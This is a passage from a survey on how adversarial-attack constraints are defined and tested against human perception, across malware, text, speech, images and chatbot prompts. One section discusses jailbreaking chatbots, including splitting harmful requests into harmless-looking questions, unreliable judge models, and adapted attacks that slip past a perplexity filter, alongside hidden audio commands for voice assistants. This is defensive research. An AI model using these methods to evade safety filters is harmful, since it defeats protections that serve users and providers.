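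Programs are harder to constrain. Their labels are clearer than those of images, but nobody can list all the edits that leave a program's function intact. For example, deleting a block of code is harmless if the block never runs, but no general method can determine whether an arbitrary block will ever run. Any list of provably safe edits will therefore leave out some other safe ones. Pierazzi and colleagues likewise consider it infeasible to define a fixed set of edits that covers every kind of program behaviour.

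A robustness score then applies only to the edits on the evaluator's list. In the realistic malware attack that Dyrmishi and colleagues used, none of the edits affect one large group of features, although an attacker could change those features. The 95.24% in their table therefore doesn't apply to an attacker who changes them.

Some defenders rely on a general fact about the edits instead of a list. If an attacker can only add material to a program, they can't fool a detector whose score never falls when features are added. Pierazzi and colleagues report that such detectors exist for Windows malware, but they raise many false alarms and catch 13% less malware on average. The guarantee also fails if the attacker can remove or rewrite the features that mark the program as malicious.

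## What constraints apply to text, speech and chatbot prompts?

People rarely look inside a program, but they do read reviews and listen to recordings, so what they notice matters again. Text, like a program, is also discrete. An attacker can raise a pixel value by 1/255, but even the smallest edit to text changes a whole character, and a reader who compares the two versions can usually see it.

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, therefore dropped indistinguishability and sorted the constraints on text attacks into four kinds, using Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" as an example. An attack may have to preserve the meaning, which rules out changing "a summer's day" to "a winter's day". It may have to be grammatical, which rules out "Shall I compares thee". It may have to keep most of the original characters.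 It may also have to look unaltered, which rules out "Am I gonna compare thee" because Shakespeare never wrote "gonna". The constraints that apply depend on the attacker. Someone trying to fool a plagiarism checker needs good grammar, but someone distributing a pirated document can leave signs of tampering because its readers don't mind them.

### One word can reverse the meaning

Replacing "summer's" with "winter's" in Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" changes only one of its eight words. Like a pixel norm, a limit on the number of changed words is flawed because it ignores which words change.

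Most word-substitution attacks instead allow only replacements that a program scores as similar. The program represents each word as an embedding, a list of numbers that places words with similar uses close together. "Summer" and "winter" have similar uses too, so attackers often choose embeddings that someone has adjusted to push synonyms together and opposites apart. The usual score for two embeddings u and v is their cosine similarity,

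cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖),

which is 1 when they point the same way. If both have length 1, then ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2cos(u, v), so a minimum similarity of 0.9 is the same as a maximum L2 distance of about 0.45. The constraint is an L2 budget again, applied to embeddings instead of pixels.

TextFooler, a widely used attack from 2019, sets the minimum at 0.5, which allows an L2 distance of 1. It also requires the whole altered passage to score as similar to the original. In one film review, it changed "a story powerful enough to leave the screen sizzling with intrigue" to "a story pompous enough to leave the screen sizzling with plots". The classifier's label changed from positive to negative, which counted as a successful attack, although many readers would agree with the new label.

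### What readers made of the altered texts

Morris and colleagues took 100 successful attacks for each combination of attack and dataset, and had ten online workers rate whether each change preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and an older method, GeneticAttack, averaged 2.70. Both fell short of 4 ("agree"), the minimum the researchers had set. They asked about meaning rather than similarity because people tend to call two passages similar if they share most of their words, even when the meanings differ.

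They then used human ratings to choose stricter thresholds, 0.9 for words and 0.98 for whole passages, and added a grammar checker. The table compares TextFooler before and after these changes, with ranges across datasets.

| Measure | Original TextFooler | Stricter version |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning preserved, out of 5 | 3.05 to 3.41 | 3.94 to 4.18 |
| Accuracy of people telling altered texts from real ones | 69.2% | 58.8% |
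| Attacks that fooled the classifier | 85.0% to 95.1% | 5.3% to 14.8% |

Most of the apparent vulnerability came from bad synonyms. When the researchers removed only the limit on word similarity, the attack success rate rose back to between 52.9% and 87.1%. Removing the grammar checker hardly changed the rate.

Loose thresholds had also distorted comparisons between attacks. TextFooler's reported success rate was higher than GeneticAttack's, but when Morris and colleagues gave both search methods the same constraints, GeneticAttack's succeeded slightly more often, by 95.0% to 91.1% with the loose thresholds and 12.0% to 10.6% with the strict ones. The low success rates under the strict thresholds don't establish that the classifier can handle rewording in general, because these attacks swap individual words and don't rephrase whole sentences.

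A larger study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), tested nine word-substitution attacks on short film and service reviews. Each of the 378 adults recruited first judged five altered and five unaltered reviews, one at a time. They gave 72% of the altered reviews their original label, compared with 89% of the unaltered ones. They suspected that a computer had altered 60% of the altered reviews and 21% of the unaltered ones. Changing more words made readers more suspicious but had no measurable effect on whether they chose the original label.

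Readers agreed with the original label for only 55.4% of the texts from two of the attacks, BAE and CLARE, when guessing would give 50%. For TextFooler the figure was 85.9%, not significantly different from unaltered reviews. This is compatible with TextFooler's low ratings for preserving meaning, because a review can lose much of what it said and still be recognisably negative. Keeping the label may be enough to test a classifier, but a scammer needs the altered text to convey the same message.

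Dyrmishi and colleagues also found that readers reported new grammatical errors in about 40% of the altered texts, while a standard grammar checker found errors in only 17.7%. Morris and colleagues used the same checker, so their stricter attack probably still introduced some errors that readers would notice.

People find these constraints hard to satisfy too. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people altered film reviews word by word under strict rules and fooled the classifier about half the time. Their texts were about as natural and grammatical as those from automated attacks, so some of the awkwardness seems to come from swapping single words rather than from automation.

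### Characters that readers cannot see

One kind of text change can't be seen on a screen. Computers store each character as a number, and some characters with different numbers look the same, such as the Latin and Cyrillic versions of the letter "a". Others, such as the zero-width space, don't appear at all. Software can therefore receive different characters while the reader sees the same sentence, much as the phishing contestants rewrote a page's code without changing its appearance.

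A defender can remove much of this difference by converting lookalike characters to a standard form and deleting invisible ones before the model processes the text. But converting every Cyrillic letter would corrupt Russian text, and ordinary Persian spelling uses an invisible character to keep letters from joining. The clean-up rule therefore has to depend on context, for instance by flagging words that mix two alphabets.

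### Hiding sound below the threshold of hearing

Speech has a constraint based on measurements of what people can hear. A loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible, an effect called masking. MP3 compression uses masking to discard parts of a recording that listeners won't miss. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (Schönherr, Kohls et al., 2018) used MP3's thresholds for audibility, which come from listening experiments, to decide where an attacker could add sound.

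Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, computed the limit in four steps:

1. Cut the recording into overlapping windows, each about an eighth of a second long, and measure the power at each frequency.
2. Find the loud peaks that can mask other sounds.
3. Work out how much power a sound near each peak can have and still go unheard, and combine the results with the quietest sound a person can hear in silence. This gives a threshold θ(k) for each frequency k.
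4. Compare the power of the added sound, p(k), with θ(k), and penalise the attack by the average of max(p(k) − θ(k), 0).

The thresholds are in decibels, so they have a physical meaning that an LPIPS score lacks. They are also easy to use when searching for a perturbation, because the attack can reduce the added sound only at the frequencies where it is too strong.

Qin and colleagues developed an attack that made a speech recogniser transcribe a sentence of the attacker's choice every time. They tested 100 of the altered recordings on 80 online listeners, along with recordings from an earlier attack that limited only the largest change in the waveform (an L-infinity limit).

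| Listeners' answers | Unaltered | Waveform limit | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard noise in a single clip | 19% | 66% | 23% |
| Called the clip identical to the original | 85% | 24% | 76% |
| Picked the original as more natural | 50% (chance) | 82% | 66% |

Listeners took the masked clips for clean recordings when they heard them alone, but could sometimes tell them from the originals in a direct comparison. Schönherr and colleagues had a similar result. Their 22 listeners transcribed altered and unaltered speech equally well, with word error rates of 12.61% and 12.59%, and none of them made out the hidden text. In a separate side-by-side test, listeners usually rated the original's sound quality higher. Tests without the original matter more for a command hidden in a television advertisement, because viewers don't have the original for comparison.

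Masking has not always worked this well. In *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023), 25 listeners rated 82% of the original recordings as clean but only 36% of the masked ones. The masking thresholds are approximations, and an attack that adds as much noise as they allow will be audible where they are set too high.

Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, responded by lowering every threshold by 12 decibels, which cuts the allowed power to about one-sixteenth. They attacked programs that remove background noise from speech and made the output unintelligible. Fifteen audio and multimedia researchers tried to tell attacked inputs from unaltered ones and were right 59% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The difference was not statistically significant, but the test used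 only 12 pairs of clips and listeners differed widely, so the result doesn't rule out that some people heard the attack.

The constraint works less well for sound played through a loudspeaker, as a hidden command to a voice assistant would have to be. When Qin and colleagues designed their attack to survive simulated room echoes, listeners heard noise in 83% of the altered clips, compared with 6% of the clean ones. Schwarzer and colleagues had to restore 6 of their 12 decibels for simulated rooms, which made slight crackling audible.

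*Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) describes an attack that treats the hearing threshold as adjustable. It raises the threshold by up to 40 decibels, which allows 10,000 times the power, and adds an L2 budget. *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (2025) instead uses the older L-infinity limit on the waveform and describes the result as effectively undetectable, although the added sound comes before the speech, where there is little to mask it.

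Defenders can use masking too, because a model can recognise speech without the sounds that people can't hear. *Dompteur* (2021) presents a defence that forces attackers to make audible changes, and a listening test confirmed that people could hear them.

### Why vision has no settled counterpart

Vision has masking too, since texture hides static, so the lack of an agreed visual threshold needs another explanation.

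One reason may be that image researchers needed it less. Qin and colleagues observed that a small Lp norm was already enough to make attacks on ordinary image classifiers invisible, whereas two-thirds of listeners heard noise in the equivalent speech attack. Viewing conditions are probably another reason. What people can see depends on how far they are from the screen and where they look, and they can study a still picture for as long as they like. Hearing also depends on volume and equipment, but listeners hear a sound only once unless they replay it.

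More importantly, masking addresses a narrower question than the one image researchers have been asking. It sets a limit on faint added noise, and that limit can rule out a change nobody would hear. Suppose a recording contains a steady tone of 1,000 cycles per second, and an attacker delays it by half a millisecond. Every peak now falls where a trough was, so the difference between the two recordings is a tone with twice the amplitude of the original. No masking threshold would allow that, yet the two recordings sound the same. The same problem arises when the striped image is shifted by one pixel.

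A visual masking model could have the same fault, and would still exclude the rotations, crops and blurs that real attackers use. Audio researchers face this problem when they go beyond faint noise. *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (2025) had 200 volunteers compare original and altered music across 18,000 pairs of clips. The researchers concluded that existing measures needed to match listeners' judgments better and trained a new one, much as image researchers had done with LPIPS.

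### Chatbot prompts have no original

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chatbot to produce something its safeguards should block. Rando and colleagues argued in 2025 that jailbreaking is a harder problem to define than adversarial images. In 2026 they retitled the paper *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*.

An attack on an image classifier has to preserve what the original image showed, because that determines the correct label. A chatbot should never give instructions for a bomb, whatever the prompt, so an attack on it has no original to stay close to and no correct label to preserve. Researchers therefore nearly always let the attacker write anything, and some also let the attacker retrain the model or delete parts of it. It isn't clear which successes should count. For example, a prompt that asks the chatbot to repeat a harmful passage may work, but it reveals little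 about the model.

A jailbreak's success is hard to measure because "harmful" has no formal definition. Early studies searched the chatbot's answer for set phrases, and most now use another language model to judge it. Some of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even if it is useless to an attacker. For *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024), two of the researchers labelled 2,000 answers by hand. The judge they had chosen matched their labels 92% of the time but missed 18% of the successful jailbreaks, and another judge missed 52%.

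A defence can also get an inflated score if it resembles the judge. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give the extreme case of a defence that blocks every answer the judge would label unsafe, which would get a perfect score by definition. A chatbot that refuses every request would also look perfectly safe, so evaluators have to measure usefulness as well.

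Defences are hard to compare for two further reasons. Companies change their chatbots without announcing it, so two teams may test different versions. And the best attacks often come from people rather than programs, so an evaluator can't just run a standard attack such as AutoAttack on every model.

#### Four replies

The 2026 version of the paper discusses four opposing views. According to the first, the problem looks harder because researchers have moved from toy problems to real security. They could have invented a toy version for chatbots, such as a limit on the length of an added phrase, but mostly chose not to. This account is fair, but it doesn't give anyone a way to compare defences.

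On the second view, chatbots may be easier to secure. An image classifier must output "guacamole" for guacamole but not for a cat, whereas a chatbot only has to avoid certain outputs, whatever the prompt. Rando and colleagues answer that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions, which makes it hard to define and test whether a chatbot avoids a harmful output altogether. Even so, a useful chatbot that resists every prompt is at least logically possible, while no useful image classifier can be robust to every input. The goal for chatbots is therefore coherent without a constraint on prompts, though measuring progress still requires one.

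The third view is that several layers of imperfect defence may be enough in practice. Rando and colleagues agree that such systems have protected users, but object that complicated and secret defences are hard for outsiders to test. The fourth view is that newer models are already harder to break. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true for typical attacks, but see little improvement against the strongest ones, which matter more as models become more capable.

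They recommend that each paper state whether it demonstrates a real danger or studies a well-defined problem for scientific reasons. For the second purpose, they want a constraint as precise as the Lp norm, despite its faults.

### Limiting how unusual a prompt looks

Boreiko and colleagues proposed a constraint that needs no original. It measures how unlike ordinary text a prompt is, using counts of adjacent pairs of tokens (words or pieces of words) in a collection of about a trillion tokens. The estimated probability that token b follows token a is

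P(b | a) = (number of times b follows a) / (number of times a appears),

with 1 added to each pair's count so that an unseen pair doesn't get a probability of zero. Eight tokens in a row contain seven pairs, and their perplexity is

(1/P₁ × 1/P₂ × … × 1/P₇)^(1/7).

If each token had a one-in-1,000 chance of following the last, the perplexity would be 1,000. The constraint forbids any prompt containing eight consecutive tokens with a perplexity of 38,276 or more, a limit that 99.9% of ordinary text passes. Because the score is calculated from a table of counts, it avoids the circularity of relying on one neural network to define a fair test of another.

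The researchers tried five automated attacks on ten openly available models, using 300 harmful requests. Two, PRS and GCG, search for effective strings of tokens and tend to produce gibberish. The other three are designed to produce more fluent text. The table shows average success rates without the limit, and with it after the researchers adapted each attack.

| Attack | No limit | Perplexity limit |
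|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 10% |

The limit blocked nearly all the gibberish from the original PRS and GCG attacks, but the success rate of the adapted PRS attack fell by only seven percentage points on average. Testing only the original attacks would have made the defence look excellent. A stricter limit, which would reject about one in twenty ordinary texts, kept the success rate of PRS below about 25% on one older model, Llama 2.

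The perplexity limit does little against fluent attacks, because a persuasive lie or an invented role is made of ordinary word pairs. Fluent attacks succeeded less often in these tests, but the ones tested were automated and confined to a single message. Rando and colleagues cite evidence that human attackers, who can spread a request over a conversation, still do better than automated methods. The limit is therefore useful for comparing attacks that search for odd strings of tokens, but it barely restricts a skilled person.

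The filter also penalises some languages. When Boreiko and colleagues translated their requests, it rejected 0.3% of the English versions, 29.0% of the German and 68.7% of the Finnish, even though the Finnish sentences were normal. The text collection was officially English only, so the filter treated these sentences as unusual partly because they were not in English.

A perplexity limit has an advantage over a pixel norm because a chatbot's provider can enforce it using the prompt alone. Checking whether an uploaded photograph is within 8/255 of the original would require the original, which only the attacker has. Attackers have no reason to write ordinary-looking prompts unless a filter forces them to, so the limit describes their behavior only where a provider runs one.

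## How can a constraint be checked against human judgement?

An LPIPS budget, a list of transformations and a limit on word similarity are all guesses about what people will accept. Researchers can test such a guess by showing people the inputs that the constraint allows. Some have instead dropped the formula and let human judges decide which inputs are allowed.

### A contest with human judges

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest between attackers and defenders. Defenders would enter classifiers that answer "bird" or "bicycle", or abstain when unsure. Attackers could submit any picture, whether photographed, edited or generated from scratch. If every human judge called the picture a bird and the classifier called it a bicycle, the attacker would win. One such mistake would break a defence. The first defence to survive for 90 days would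 earn half the prize money.

A classifier that always abstained would never make a mistake, so each entry had to correctly label 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures. Defenders had to publish their code and trained models, which let attackers make unlimited attempts on their own computers. But people had to check every submission, so a team could submit only ten pictures a day.

The organisers chose birds and bicycles because people can easily tell them apart. They planned to throw out unclear pictures and ambiguous ones, such as a bird riding a bicycle. Requiring the judges to be unanimous gives strong protection against invalid images but excludes some valid ones. Suppose five judges each have a 90% chance of recognising a slightly odd bird, independently of one another. All five will recognise it only 59% of the time, while a majority will do so 99% of the time.

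Before opening the contest, the organisers wanted defenders to beat three fixed attacks: L-infinity noise, L2 noise, and rotations and shifts. The table shows the percentage of pictures each model classified correctly when it could abstain on a fifth of them, as reported on the project page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*.

| Model | Unaltered | Rotations and shifts | L-infinity | L2 |
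|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, trained on ImageNet | 100 | 92.2 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| Ordinary, trained on birds and bicycles | 98.8 | 49.5 | 2.5 | 8.0 |
| TRADESv2 (January 2019) | 100 | 99.5 | 100 | 95.0 |
| DeepMind's entry (December 2019) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Brown and Olsson (2018) said in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* that the full contest would open once entrants could conclusively beat these attacks. In April 2020 the organisers wrote that DeepMind claimed to have done so, and that the organisers were verifying the entry and preparing to launch the contest. It appears never to have opened. The listing *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* on Ecosyste.ms, a software directory, still showed the same notice in July 2024 and no code changes after September 2020.

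DeepMind's perfect scores were against only three attacks, all of which defenders knew in advance. Brown and colleagues had expected many warm-up entries to do well against those attacks and fail against others.

The 2021 ImageNet competition did use human judges, though to rank attacks instead of defences. Chen and colleagues had five people compare each altered photograph with its original. A majority vote decided whether the meaning had stayed the same, and the judges also rated image quality on a five-level scale. A team's score was the sum, over all the images that fooled the model, of

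(1 if the meaning stayed the same, otherwise 0) × (average quality rating / 5).

With 5,000 images, the highest possible score was 5,000, and the winners got 2,210. Their average quality rating was 2.85 out of 5, counting any image whose meaning had changed as zero. (The paper lists level 1 as the best quality, but the formula rewards higher numbers, so the judges presumably used the opposite order.)

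Earlier rounds used a computed score that combined the attack's success rate with LPIPS and a measure of how natural the images looked as a set. Among the final top five, the team with the highest first-round score, 87.8, finished fourth once people did the judging, and the team with the lowest, 42.4, finished second. The organisers also changed the target classifiers after the first round, so the switch to human judges may not fully explain the change in ranking.

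The 2021 rules favoured small changes, while the 2018 rules would have accepted any clear picture of a bird, including one with no original.

### Do unrestricted attacks look unaltered?

Many papers on unrestricted attacks rely on automatic scores or small surveys to support the claim that their images look natural. *SCOOTER* provides a definition that researchers can test. People rate single pictures from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). An altered image is Δ-imperceptible if

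|its average rating − the average rating of unaltered images| ≤ Δ,

where Δ is a tolerance, which the researchers set at 0.2. To count as an unrestricted adversarial example, the image must also fool the model and keep the label that people most often give the original.

The unaltered images are other pictures from the same source, so the altered image doesn't have to resemble its own original. An altered ImageNet photograph can look badly lit, for instance, because many unaltered ones do. This comparison suits an attack such as a doctored advertisement, whose viewers never see the original.

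In practice the test compares averages over all of an attack's images, since a single image may get only one or two ratings. An attack can therefore pass even if some of its images are obvious fakes. Suppose unaltered images average 0.9, and 95% of the altered ones match that average while the other 5% are obvious fakes that score −2. The two averages would differ by only 0.145.

*SCOOTER* compares the average scores of attacked and unaltered images using an equivalence test, which starts from the assumption that the averages differ by more than 0.2. An attack passes only if there is strong evidence that its average is within 0.2 of the average for unaltered images, so too little data counts against it. An ordinary significance test would be unsuitable because it looks for evidence that the averages differ, and a small study may find none because it collected too little data.

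The team simulated smaller studies from its first three experiments and based the tolerance on how much the average rating for unaltered photographs varied across them. The tolerance therefore reflects random variation in the ratings, not how much suspicion a real attacker can risk.

Participants first had to pass a colour-blindness test and pick out the modified picture in at least five of six pairs. Each then rated 50 unaltered and 50 altered photographs and completed six attention checks, such as a picture containing an instruction to choose a particular answer. The team invited 599 people and kept 346, who gave 34,600 ratings. More than 100 people failed the colour-blindness test, although all had said they were not colour-blind. The team suspected that some of them were not paying attention.

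The table shows results for three attacks that change colours (SemAdv, cAdv and NCF) and three that use diffusion models (DA, AdvPP and ACA). The last column gives the share of altered images that the AI model GPT-4o rated as modified.

| Attack | Fooled the classifier | Rating, altered | Rating, unaltered | Difference | GPT-4o flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | 14% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 | 89% |
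| cAdv | 31% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 | 90% |
| NCF | 92% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 | 95% |
| DA | 45% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 | 89% |
| AdvPP | 8% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 | 29% |
| ACA | 43% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 | 61% |

All six attacks failed. AdvPP came closest, but its difference of 1.11 is more than five times the tolerance, Δ, so a somewhat larger Δ would not have changed the result. AdvPP also fooled the classifier least often. NCF fooled it most often and was the easiest for people to spot.

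The study was a hard test for the attacks. The classifier was adversarially trained, so the attacks probably had to make larger changes than an ordinary model would require. Participants also knew to look for modified pictures, and people browsing a website would probably notice fewer changes. However, participants didn't have to name the object in each picture, so the study didn't check whether the altered images had kept their labels. The team observed that ACA's images only vaguely resembled the originals.

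A combined score from eight computed measures of image quality and variety gave almost the opposite ranking, with NCF first and ACA last. Sample size may explain part of this. Some of the measures, such as Fréchet distance, tend to give worse scores to small sets, and AdvPP produced only about 240 successful images, compared with about 2,700 for NCF. TOPIQ, which scores one image at a time, agreed best with people, but its correlation with their ratings rarely exceeded 0.3.

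### Viewing conditions change the answer

The unaltered photographs in the SCOOTER experiments all came from the same collection, but their average rating was 1.03 when they were mixed with NCF's images and 0.59 when they were mixed with AdvPP's. That gap of 0.44 is more than twice the tolerance. Subtle alterations seem to have made participants suspicious of every picture. A rating therefore depends partly on the other pictures in the session, so comparing ratings from separate studies is risky.

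Instructions and viewing time also affect how many perturbations people notice. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, showed 330 people examples of perturbed images and then asked them to judge single photographs of birds. Participants detected more than 80% of L-infinity perturbations at 8/255 and more than half at 4/255, but did poorly at smaller budgets. The share detected at 8/255 was about twice that in Laidlaw and colleagues' study, where people saw each picture for only a second. The two studies also used different images and attacks, which may explain part of the gap.

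In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) gave people much less time. Their 38 participants saw each photograph for about a fifteenth of a second, followed by random patterns, and then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The researchers designed the perturbations to fool ten networks at once, changing pixel values by up to 32 brightness levels. They had first added a layer to each network that imitated the eye's blurred vision away from the centre of gaze.

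People made more mistakes on these pictures than on pictures with the same perturbation added upside down, so the size of the change can't explain the whole effect. In another test, both available answers were wrong. For example, someone choosing between cat and dog might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog". People chose the targeted class more often than they would by chance.

With unlimited time, people generally recognised the original class. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports a small effect even without a time limit. People confused cats and dogs in 13.5% of the adversarially perturbed pictures, compared with 8.9% of the control pictures. The researchers thought the large perturbations might have hidden useful details.

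Results like these raise the question of whose label counts. If the correct label is whatever people say, people can never be wrong. Elsayed and colleagues treated the unaltered photograph's label as correct and assumed that unhurried viewers would still agree with it after the photograph was altered. They acknowledged that any study of fooling unhurried viewers would need a better standard than human labels. A constraint based on human judgement therefore has to specify the viewer, who may be hurried, like a driver glancing at a sign, or unhurried, like a moderator studying a reported photograph.

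In their main experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues used smaller perturbations and no time limit. Participants saw two versions of the same photograph, for example one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and chose the one that looked more like a cat. The photograph could show something unrelated, such as an omelette. With a perturbation of two brightness levels, people chose the version perturbed towards the class named in the question about 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network did so 85.3% of the time.

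Establishing a difference that small took about 390 people. People shown a single image rarely mislabelled it, even at 16 levels, so whether a two-level change counts as perceptible depends on what people are asked. A constraint that forbade any measurable effect on people would exclude the two-level change, which is only a quarter of the usual 8/255. A larger study might detect the effect of an even smaller change. Researchers therefore have to choose a tolerance, as the SCOOTER team did, and decide which human response it applies to.

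The labels that participants can choose from can also distort the result. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often predict the label a machine would give an adversarial image, even one that looked like television static. Dujmović and colleagues (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, replied that the agreement was weak and came mainly from educated guesses. Someone offered only a few labels can pick the one that best fits the colours in the picture. Agreement fell to near chance when Dujmović and colleagues controlled for the choice of images and labels.

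### Measuring when people stop recognising an image

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) proposes measuring the gap between people and models with an attack that reverses the usual rules. The attack must change the image by at least a given L2 distance while the model keeps its original, correct answer. After the change, people may no longer be able to tell what the image shows.

The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 images recognised. The model under attack scored 100% at every size, with almost complete confidence. The random noise had the same L2 size as the attack, and the second network was not used to design the attack.

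| L2 size of change | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, attacked images | 85 | 88 | 63 | 37 | 8 |
| People, random noise | 85 | 81 | 50 | 44 | 5 |
| Second network, attacked images | 93 | 96.5 | 80 | 64 | 48.5 |
| Second network, random noise | 93 | 54 | 20 | 15 | 14.5 |

This pilot had only five participants, and most of the human results rest on about 20 judgements or fewer. That is enough to establish the steep fall in recognition, but not the small differences between attacked and noisy images. The failure resembles the invariance attacks on MNIST, except that here the final image shows nothing recognisable.

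A curve like this could help set a budget because it shows roughly where the original label stops being valid. For this attack, human accuracy was still high at an L2 size of 2.5, five times the usual CIFAR-10 budget, but had dropped by the time the size reached 5. Each attack has its own curve, though, because changes of the same L2 size can differ greatly in how much they confuse people, as Sharif and colleagues found. To find a safe budget for a whole perturbation set, researchers would need the curve for whichever allowed change confuses people at the smallest size.

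### AI models as stand-in raters

Borji used the second network as a substitute for a large human study, but the pilot suggests that it was a poor one. The network overestimated human recognition of attacked images at the largest size, recognising 48.5% of them while people recognised 8%. It underestimated human recognition of images with random noise of size 5, recognising 20% while people recognised 50%. CLIP, which Borji also tried, recognised 24% of attacked images at the largest size, which is closer to the human result but still three times as high.

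GPT-4o did better at a different task, spotting modified images. *SCOOTER* adapted the participants' instructions into a prompt and showed the model one picture at a time. GPT-4o rated 96% of the unaltered photographs as real and flagged about nine in ten altered images from four of the attacks. It missed many of ACA's images and most of AdvPP's. People also found these two attacks the hardest to judge, as they had the smallest differences in the human ratings.

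GPT-4o is still useful for a first check because it is cheap. Rating all 2,966 photographs in the collection would cost about $4.90, while a full human study costs about £215. If GPT-4o flags most of an attack's images, a researcher has good reason to doubt that they look natural, but if it doesn't, the human study is still necessary.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may be better raters. Researchers would still have to check each one against human judgements, and attackers could design images to get past it, as they can with LPIPS and DreamSim.

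### Putting a person in the search

Reliable human data requires many participants because many fail the checks and each image needs several judgements. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) recruited 400 people for a study of ambiguous digits and had to exclude 154, which left about six judgements per image. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* had 64 people each judge 168 of its 1,008 images, which gave about 11 judgements per image. With 11 judgements, an estimate of the share of people who see a dog in an image could be off by up to 30 percentage points. Reducing that margin to 10 points takes about 96 judgements.

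A SCOOTER study costs £215 and collects 5,000 ratings, or about 4.3p per rating. At that price, 96 ratings for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would cost about £41,000. Adversarial training would need far more ratings. Redgrave and Czajka trained their CIFAR-10 models for 100 passes through 45,000 images, which means 4.5 million altered images for each model. Rating each one once would cost more than £190,000, and the next model would need a new set of ratings.

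Attacks have the same problem, since a search may try thousands of images before it finds one that works. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar, 2019) partly solves this by having people choose between images, which people find easier than scoring them. A program generates up to 20 altered images and discards any that the model still classifies correctly. A person picks the five that look most like the original, and the program generates new candidates based on those. In a separate test, 20 participants made similar choices.

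This method needed only about ten questions to find an adversarial example, and it succeeded even against a network trained to resist L-infinity changes. But the images were at most 40 pixels across, and finding one mistake is much easier than measuring robust accuracy. Failing to find a mistake in ten rounds of questions is little evidence that the model has none.

For now, the practical approach is to use a formula to search for adversarial images and have people check a sample of them. This check covers only the images that a particular attack found. A constraint that passes may therefore fail when someone develops a better attack, as the gap between Laidlaw and colleagues' two attacks suggests.

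## Can robustness be measured and compared across different constraints?

Suppose one classifier gets 60% of images right under L-infinity noise of 8/255, and another gets 40% right under rotations of up to 30 degrees. The first isn't necessarily more robust. Its evaluators may have used a weak attack, the rotations may be harder to resist than the noise, or its makers may have trained it on exactly the noise used in the test.

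### High scores from weak attacks

An attack can fail because the model is robust or because the search was poor. Researchers have often confused the two, even with pixel norms, which are among the easiest constraints to search. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined thirteen defences recently accepted at leading conferences. Almost all the original papers had tried adaptive attacks, which are designed for the defence being tested, but Tramèr and colleagues still broke all thirteen using only well-known techniques.

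One of these defences keeps the k strongest signals in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which signals are kept, so the output changes abruptly and the gradient is a poor guide to the attack's next step. The attackers estimated a smoother gradient from 20,000 small perturbations of the image, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 50.0% to 0.16%. Adversarial training without this defence would have been more robust.

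Another paper reported nearly 40% accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 0.5. That should have raised suspicion, because an attacker with this budget can turn every picture the same grey, so the classifier can't tell them apart. A better attack reduced the defence's accuracy to 5% at a budget of only 0.031.

No single attack would have broken all thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied, and they concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. Comparing robustness across constraints therefore requires a strong attack for every pairing of defence and constraint. Existing attacks vary widely in quality. For rotations, Engstrom and colleagues' gradient search missed most of the errors that their full grid search found.

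Adversarial training can even produce a model that blocks gradient-based searches for adversarial examples but remains vulnerable to other attacks. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained an MNIST network against L-infinity, L1 and L2 perturbations together (the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes). The network appeared to resist all three when tested with gradient attacks, but attacks that don't use gradients reduced its accuracy to 52%.

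The network had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold. Most MNIST pixels are black, and an L-infinity attacker can't raise them past that threshold. An L1 or L2 attacker can, by concentrating the perturbation on a few pixels. But the gradient at a black pixel is zero, so it doesn't indicate to a gradient attack that raising the pixel would work.

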